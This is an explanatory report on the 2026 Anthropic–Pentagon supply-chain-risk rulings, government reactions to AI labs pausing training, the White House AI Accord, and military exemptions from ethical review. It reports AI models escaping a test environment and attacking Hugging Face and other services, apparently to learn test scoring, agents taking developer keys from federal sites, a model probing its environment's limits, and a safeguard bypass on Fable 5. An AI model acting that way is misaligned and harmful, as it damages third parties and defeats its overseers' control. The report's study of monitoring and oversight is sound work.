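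This narrower fear is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in situations the testers didn't think to try, and a developer that wanted to hide a refusal in the weights would know better than its customer where to put it. The same is true of every AI supplier, but the government singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company. It conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and it did not claim that its audit of the company's existing software had found any tampering.

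Michael's complaint about an approval role came from a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have intended this as flexibility, but a commander might well prefer a flat ban to an exception that depends on someone at the company answering a call, because he can at least plan around a ban.

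The complaint about active operations concerned a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company supplying software to the military. The files do not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

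### The California ruling for Anthropic

One of Hegseth's designations rested on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed it in 2010 to protect military computer systems from tampering by suppliers, and it lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this definition as applying to covert attacks and hacks, not to a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She saw no reason to expect that months of cordial negotiation would end in sabotage.

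Hegseth had also skipped most of the law's safeguards. The law required him to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and to tell Congress which measures he had considered. In his letters to Congress, he asserted that no such measure would work but discussed no alternatives, although the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext.

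The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. But he had never withdrawn his order imposing that ban, and Lin thought he could still enforce it by quietly declining to hire contractors who disobeyed. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

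Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without those statements. Lin noted that Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and that Michael had counted its dealings with the press as part of the security risk. The same restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm.

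She held that the Fifth Amendment also entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government labelled it an adversary. Anthropic could easily have used a reply to correct Michael's mistake about its access to installed copies.

Anthropic lost one of its claims. It relied on *Youngstown*, the steel mills case, to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that it had not proved this. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

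### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Hegseth issued his other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, an excluded company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review such a decision, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*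 (2026).

The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk of the kind the act covers.

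The 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk more broadly than the older law. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority's words are quoted here from Anthropic's petition against the ruling, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic quoted them to attack them, but they fit the account by the law firm Steptoe, which also reports that the majority did not require malice.

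On this reading, Anthropic's training of Claude was enough to create the risk, because a developer arranges how a model behaves when it trains it. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could reach installed copies. Its evidence was the earlier episode of Claude declining researchers' questions, and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms of use. (This may be the operation that the unnamed executive asked about, which Lin described more mildly.)

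That is not much evidence, but the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Because national security was at stake, it also interpreted ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. A court that required proof that Claude was likely to fail in combat might have decided differently.

The majority also accepted that no less restrictive measure was available. It agreed that the Pentagon had not followed the act's procedures for notifying a company before excluding it, but considered the error harmless because a chance to respond beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision. In its view, Anthropic had a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards. The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company, but saw no connection between the two because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for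 refusing a contract term.

According to Steptoe, Henderson thought the 2018 act requires the same malicious intent as the older law, and so would have ruled that Hegseth used it unlawfully. The wording gives her some support, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. But the majority could point out that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018.

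### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed designations under different statutes. The D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. It did not dispute Lin's findings that the older law requires one and that Anthropic had none.

Lin's injunction stops agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban and the Pentagon from enforcing its boycott. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. A missile maker can generally still use Claude for its payroll, but not to perform a military contract covered by the exclusion. According to the analysis on Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer gives them specific written instructions. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly.

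The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile because both courts considered largely the same events. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Both decisions can still bind the parties because they govern different designations. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, so her court does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. When Lin ruled, the Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against her earlier, temporary injunction at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit decided its case.

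The timing somewhat supports the D.C. Circuit's view of the motive. Hegseth announced the penalty on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term. If the company had signed by the deadline, it would presumably have avoided the designation. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from a later government filing, in which officials said they feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. That filing shows what government lawyers argued in the summer, but it is weaker evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February if Anthropic had agreed.

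Lin has better evidence on the severity of the punishment. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why agencies with no part in national defence had to stop using it, or why a missile maker could not use it for payroll. Amodei had also criticised military uses of AI before the ultimatum, in an essay in January and a newspaper interview on 12 February. The contract dispute probably led the Pentagon to drop Anthropic, and anger at Anthropic's public stand probably made the penalties harsher. The D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower measure, and Lin struck down the wider ones.

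The D.C. Circuit's ruling on advance notice may conflict with its own recent decision. On 18 August it ruled in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company without first giving it a chance to respond. Lin quoted the judges in that case as saying that they "cannot presume" that an earlier opportunity to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case concluded that it would have made none. The cases may differ enough to justify this, since the Pentagon had spent months negotiating with Anthropic and knew its position on the contract. But knowing that position did not mean understanding the company's technology, and Michael was wrong about how it worked.

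### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor.

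That complaint has some merit. Nearly every software company decides what its product will and will not do, and most sell it with terms of use. If "manipulate" means "arrange, operate, or control", the main protection these companies have left is the requirement that the Pentagon's fears be reasonable.

The government filed its opposition to a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A think tank aligned with Trump had already urged the full court to refuse the rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A developer that publicly warns about its technology can therefore expect opponents to use the warnings against it in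 court.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and courts of appeals grant few petitions for full-court review. News coverage up to late November did not report a decision on the petition.

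### If Anthropic had objected to the model itself

Anthropic objected to two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon worried that Claude or Anthropic would refuse to do something the military needed. Nobody in either court case alleged that Claude was misaligned, or that the Pentagon was keeping a system running after its maker had judged it dangerous.

The rulings still affect a developer that wants to withdraw a faulty model. Suppose the maker of the report sorter finds that it ranks urgent reports too low, and retrains it to refuse to rank reports until engineers have fixed the fault. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon could treat the refusal as a supply-chain risk as long as it reasonably feared that the refusal could disrupt its work, even if the maker's motive was good.

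Exclusion would at least take the sorter out of service, as its maker wanted. But it would also hurt the maker's other defence business, so a company with several military products would have reason to fix the fault quietly or put off looking for it. Lin's ruling gives some protection to a company that speaks up, because it forbids the government from punishing the warning itself, though the Pentagon could still stop buying from the company.

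Neither court decided whether the government may force a developer to keep a system in service. Lin's temporary injunction of 26 March suspended Hegseth's directive, including the transition order, less than a month after he issued it. Anthropic had been willing to help with the transition, so it had no reason to ask either court whether a president can prosecute a supplier that refuses.

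## How governments responded when developers paused in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work for safety reasons at least three times in 2026, and Anthropic did so at least once. Officials therefore had several chances to press the companies to continue. The officials quoted in coverage of these events mostly left such decisions to the companies, but the pauses also had very little effect on the armed forces.

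### What stopped and what continued

In July OpenAI described a new model that, unlike earlier ones, often kept looking for ways around the limits of its test environment instead of stopping and returning to the user. The company had already paused internal use of it.

A more serious incident took place on 11–13 July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

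OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. One reason was the attack, and the other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in OpenAI's safety rules.

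OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. The company restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs, safety evaluations, other research and work on customer products had continued throughout. Later news reports that OpenAI had halted development that summer overstated what it did.

OpenAI also made it easier to stop work in future. Under its new monitoring rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

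The next pause, at OpenAI, followed the September incident in which a research model got limited internet access. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models, and ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It must therefore have begun on about 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had found before it resumed training.

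Many people first heard of the September pause alongside a separate disclosure by OpenAI. On Friday 25 September, the company said that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer, and it announced the pause a few hours later. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, agents had found developer keys at the Education Department, and others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere. The dates suggest that the escape, not this disclosure, caused the pause.

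On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, it said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it stopped only part of its research and testing.

### What the armed forces stood to lose

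OpenAI's August announcement does not mention military or government customers. An exemption for them would have made little difference, because the company had stopped training and testing models that customers did not yet have, and the models they already used kept working.

The Pentagon mainly lost time, since a pause in training can delay the next model. The delay did not breach Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models, because that deadline runs from public release. Losing 11 days would only slightly raise the chance of a rival overtaking, unless the race was extremely close.

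The government also had reason to welcome the September pause, because OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving on its websites. The two agencies involved played down the incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had accessed no private information, and the Education Department said it had found no evidence that they had affected its website or databases. The Associated Press report quotes no official who objected to the pause.

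These pauses are therefore a weak test of whether states push developers to carry on. A better test would be a case where a developer wanted to withdraw a model the military was using every day, or stopped training for long enough to lose its lead, but neither happened at OpenAI.

### Official replies to a call for a slower pace

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

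Emil Michael, who had spent the winter negotiating with Amodei, gave a television interview four days later. He opposed state ownership of AI companies and new pre-release rules for models, and doubted that any regulation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. BOL News reported that he also suggested companies could voluntarily pause some of their work while they tried to understand the risks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accepted that companies might pause on their own.

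Michael's position fits with his earlier insistence that Anthropic could not restrict how the Pentagon used Claude. In both cases he wanted to leave decisions to whoever was already responsible, the company for its research and the military for its operations. He did not discuss what should happen when a developer wants to withdraw a model the military already uses, which neither position clearly covers.

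Cameron Stanley was less accommodating. He made his remark about "unilateral disarmament" on 23 September, in reply to calls for a slowdown and hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States. Stanley acknowledged that any technology carries risks, but said the country needed to keep pushing for dominance in AI. According to MeriTalk, he also said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 users of AI across the whole department before its launch. OpenAI's pause had begun but was not yet public, so Stanley was probably arguing against a general slowdown rather than that decision.

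President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and a "scam". After his meeting with Xi, and a day after OpenAI's pause became public, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China "by a lot". He refused to impose a slowdown, but in the remarks the Associated Press quoted, he did not tell OpenAI to resume training.

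A large lead is an odd reason to refuse to slow down, since a country far ahead can pause with less risk of being overtaken. The reason makes more sense if the aim is to keep the lead as large as possible, or if Trump thought a slowdown would last once it started.

On the day Stanley spoke, however, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. He also wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. If Congress passed such a bill, a company could stop without wondering whether its American competitors would too.

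### A promise to pause that depends on competitors

Seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the pledge, took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy covers the development of Anthropic's models, whereas Hegseth's ultimatum concerned two military uses of Claude.

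Under the old pledge, a company that found its safeguards inadequate had to consider only whether it could fix them, but now it must also consider how close its competitors are. Suppose two developers are two weeks apart, each distrusts its newest model, and each has a policy like Anthropic's. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has promised to stop. Both may carry on without any official asking them to, even though both would rather that everyone paused.

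The argument from rivalry, applied to companies instead of countries, is a reasonable defence of the change. It is strongest when competitors really are less careful, but most developers tend to believe that about each other.

The change also weakens the commitment when it may be needed most. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities take the fewest precautions when the leaders are close together. Anthropic's revised policy lets the commitment lapse in the same situation. A government that wanted the company to continue might only need to persuade it that a rival was close behind, perhaps by sharing intelligence that the company could not check.

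The policy allows Anthropic to pause even when it does not require a pause, and the company suspended part of its work that summer. Amodei's proposal for coordination would also address the problem. If the leading companies slowed down together and each could check that the others had done so, none would need a large lead in order to stop.

### When the government wanted a model held back

In June, Washington made two requests in the opposite direction. In one, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners before offering it more widely. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview.

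The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and Kratsios's office, and concerned how people might misuse the model. OpenAI complied but said it did not want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

In the same month, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response to an order of 12 June that imposed export controls. Fable 5 was a version of Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos, with extra safeguards that made it suitable for public use.

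The cause was a report that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), a researcher at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, found the method, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. The government feared that attackers could use the method to unlock Mythos's hacking abilities.

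Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed how serious the finding was. The company said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. It said that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would essentially stop all new frontier model releases.

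Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, explained the government's position to a House committee in July. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm, and said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. The government had not asked other departments to review the order, and Kessler said it did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

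Both sides therefore accept that a reported weakness in the safeguards led to the order. They disagree about how serious the weakness was, and outsiders have little evidence for judging this. The letter to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern, and the company had a commercial interest in how it described the method because it wanted its product back on sale.

In this dispute, the developer wanted to keep a powerful model running and the government wanted it restricted. This shows that officials in Washington do not always press for more AI. In June, their fear of misuse outweighed the commercial side of the race with China. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the release of Fable 5 on 30 June, he presented that too as strengthening "America's leadership in AI".

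### Keeping access while restricting the public's

A government can decide that a model is too dangerous for the public and keep using it. With a hosted service, the developer only has to keep some accounts open and close the rest. Anthropic had released an early version of Mythos to only around 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, which was using the model in April even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic.

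Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that, according to the NSA's chief, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a test. But an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model found certain vulnerabilities within hours and could not necessarily exploit them that fast, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*. On either account, a government and its intelligence agencies would want to have the model and keep it from their enemies.

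The June order only partly protected the state's own access. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though they may have kept earlier versions. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had already received a preview of Mythos, and some of them kept it after the order, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

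Government agencies were then among the first to get the newer model back. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). He lifted the remaining controls four days later, which ended the state's advantage over the public, but the same method could have kept that advantage in place for years.

Reddie thinks policymakers are increasingly asking who may use a model, and for what, instead of whether it should exist. Limits on use help when the danger comes from the user, such as a criminal who would use a model to break into banks. They do much less about a misaligned model, which has the same fault in every office where it runs.

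A state's restriction on public access to a system is poor evidence that it would agree to stop using the system itself. Suppose the maker of the report sorter finds that it buries urgent reports. A government that withdrew the sorter from banks and newspapers but kept it for the ministry would protect the public from the fault and leave its own analysts exposed. It would also remove most of the users who could notice the problem and complain about it openly.

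### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies signed the one-page document voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the approach "self-policing".

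Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. Under the Accord, an internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures that any problems are fixed. The Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The companies are to work out standards among themselves.

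None of these commitments requires a company to stop a model that fails its tests, or protects a company that decides to stop one. They might still help a developer under pressure to keep one running. If an outside auditor and a board committee have both documented a fault, a chief executive will find it harder to give in quietly, and officials will find it harder to dismiss the warning as a political gesture. That depends on whether the auditor may see the systems the company runs for the military, which the Accord does not specify.

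Enforcement is also uncertain. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Until then, the government's best legal tool may be the Federal Trade Commission's general power to act against companies that deceive consumers. That power might cover a signatory that advertised an independent audit it never had.

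On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

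The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. It must also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents. Trump's announcement did not say the Force could give orders, and nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out.

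Its members can still act through their own offices. Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, and Ferguson's commission can investigate companies. The Commerce Department is not represented among the four, so Michael would need its help to carry out his threat to use export controls.

Clayton has given some idea of how he would weigh a request to stop. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, adding that falling behind increases the danger from adversaries. He also expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry, as it did in finance, where regulators and banks worked out models of risk together. A developer with a frightening test result would have somewhere to take it, but the official in charge has said that delay is dangerous.

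## How military programmes are exempted from civilian ethical review

In civilian ethical review, a body outside the military chain of command examines a programme's risks to people. A university that wants to test a new drug on students, for example, needs permission from an ethics board, which can refuse. But a defence ministry that wants an AI model to help choose targets usually needs permission only from its own officials. If an outside body had the power to act, a developer could bring it a warning that a military customer had ignored.

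Ethical review can be ineffective because a law exempts the programme, an official waives the rule, secrecy hides the facts, or the reviewer belongs to the body under review. Each of these leaves fewer people able to discover that a system is dangerous or insist on stopping it, though none amounts to ordering a developer to keep it running. The record for AI covers only a few years, but military research on people has a much longer one, and many of its files are now public.

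### Programmes the law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sets duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in sensitive fields like hiring and policing, though some of these duties have yet to take effect. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European ministry can run the report sorter without meeting those duties. If the maker also sold the sorter to the police, the act would cover it there, but the ministry would not have to act on any fault the police found.

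EU lawmakers reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to member states, and that international law is better suited to the use of lethal force than product rules are. But there is little international law on autonomous weapons. At UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, the United States and Russia got negotiators to delete draft requirements that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack and that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post report, adds that the UN switched off its cameras and asked civil society groups to leave the room. The deletions weakened a draft and did not change existing law.

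The most detailed public rule on autonomous weapons in the United States is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

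The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore covers neither the report sorter nor a frontier model that breaks into enemy networks by itself. Weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous and are exempt from the most senior review. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if a model inside it ranks the targets and an officer picks from the top of the list, even if the officer rarely disagrees with the model.

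Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks are also exempt from the senior review. An article in War on the Rocks defends this exemption on the grounds that such weapons have existed for decades and other review processes already cover them. That argument is good for a gun that shoots down missiles but less convincing for newer AI. The directive requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons but has no specific protocols for it, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out.

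Judges created an older legal exemption, which removed review after harm had occurred. In 1958 James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered to test protective clothing against chemical weapons, and Army researchers secretly gave him LSD. He learned this in 1975, when the Army wrote to him about a follow-up study. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he could not sue the responsible officials for damages because his injury arose from military service. The majority did not want courts second-guessing military discipline.

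### Waiving the review of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon that does fall under the senior review needs approval twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
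| Before fielding | The undersecretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests show that the weapon is reliable in realistic conditions. Operators can understand it and switch it off. Somebody will monitor it for changes, and engineers can reprogram it quickly. A full legal review is complete. |

The checks are demanding, and the directive also requires the Pentagon to be able to deactivate any AI that shows unintended behaviour. A developer with a misaligned model would want the same ability.

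However, any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to disclose it. A waiver removes the senior review, but the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review by the service concerned still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the provision a significant loophole.

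People outside the Pentagon can't easily tell how often officials have waived the senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review for any that did. The first seems more likely for 2019. In December 2024 Congress ordered the Pentagon to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, which should help legislators more than the public.

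Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum may offer another way to avoid the review. It created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the directive is not a statute.

In October 2024, President Biden's administration issued rules for intelligence and defence agencies, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It banned some uses of AI and required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for others that could seriously affect people. An agency's own chief AI officer could waive these requirements by finding that they would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The finding had to be in writing, so an inspector could examine it later.

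Trump replaced this system in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It cancelled Biden's national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, although Trump did not name it. He gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and to update Directive 3000.09.

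The directive was due in early September. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August, and Adevărul reported that the Pentagon had published no replacement by the end of September. The rules described above are therefore the latest public ones.

NSPM-11 has a much stricter waiver than Directive 3000.09. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency can grant an exception for up to a year. The agency's head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Directive 3000.09 sets neither requirement when the deputy secretary exempts an autonomous weapon from review.

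### The consent waiver in the Gulf War

Before the Gulf War, American commanders feared that Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, would attack with nerve gas or germ weapons. The military had pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to make nerve-gas treatment work better, and a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a civilian agency, had approved neither for these uses, so the law normally required each soldier's informed consent. The Pentagon had to ask the FDA to waive that requirement.

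In the autumn of 1990, the Pentagon asked the FDA to allow drugs to be given to soldiers without their consent. It argued that asking each soldier for consent was not feasible in combat, and that one soldier's refusal could endanger others. Less than two months later, on 21 December, the FDA issued a rule that allowed it to waive consent for particular drugs. It then granted waivers for both products.

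An anonymous soldier challenged the rule in *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991). The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, held that courts could review the rule but upheld it because the drug law already excused consent where obtaining it was "not feasible".

About 250,000 troops took the pills. Iraq did not attack them with nerve gas, so the war did not show whether the pills worked. Researchers have disagreed about whether the pills contributed to veterans' later illnesses. In 2003 the FDA approved the pills for military use against the nerve agent soman, relying on animal tests because researchers could not ethically expose people to it.

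The Pentagon managed the waiver badly. In 1997 the FDA complained that the military had failed to give many troops the required information and had kept inadequate records, which made it harder to determine the drugs' effects. In 1998 Congress gave the president sole authority to grant such waivers, which must be in writing. An official who wants another waiver must now persuade the president to sign it and take responsibility for it.

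### Rules that nobody could read

The Pentagon adopted strong consent rules long before the Gulf War. On 26 February 1953, Defence Secretary Charles Wilson sent the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force a memorandum on human experiments related to atomic, biological and chemical warfare. He drew on the Nuremberg Code, the principles that American judges set out after trying Nazi doctors, and added that each volunteer must consent in writing before a witness.

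Wilson's memorandum was classified Top Secret until 1975, so a researcher without the right clearance could not read the rules he was supposed to follow, and his subjects had no way to know when he was breaking them. Army researchers gave Stanley LSD five years after Wilson signed it.

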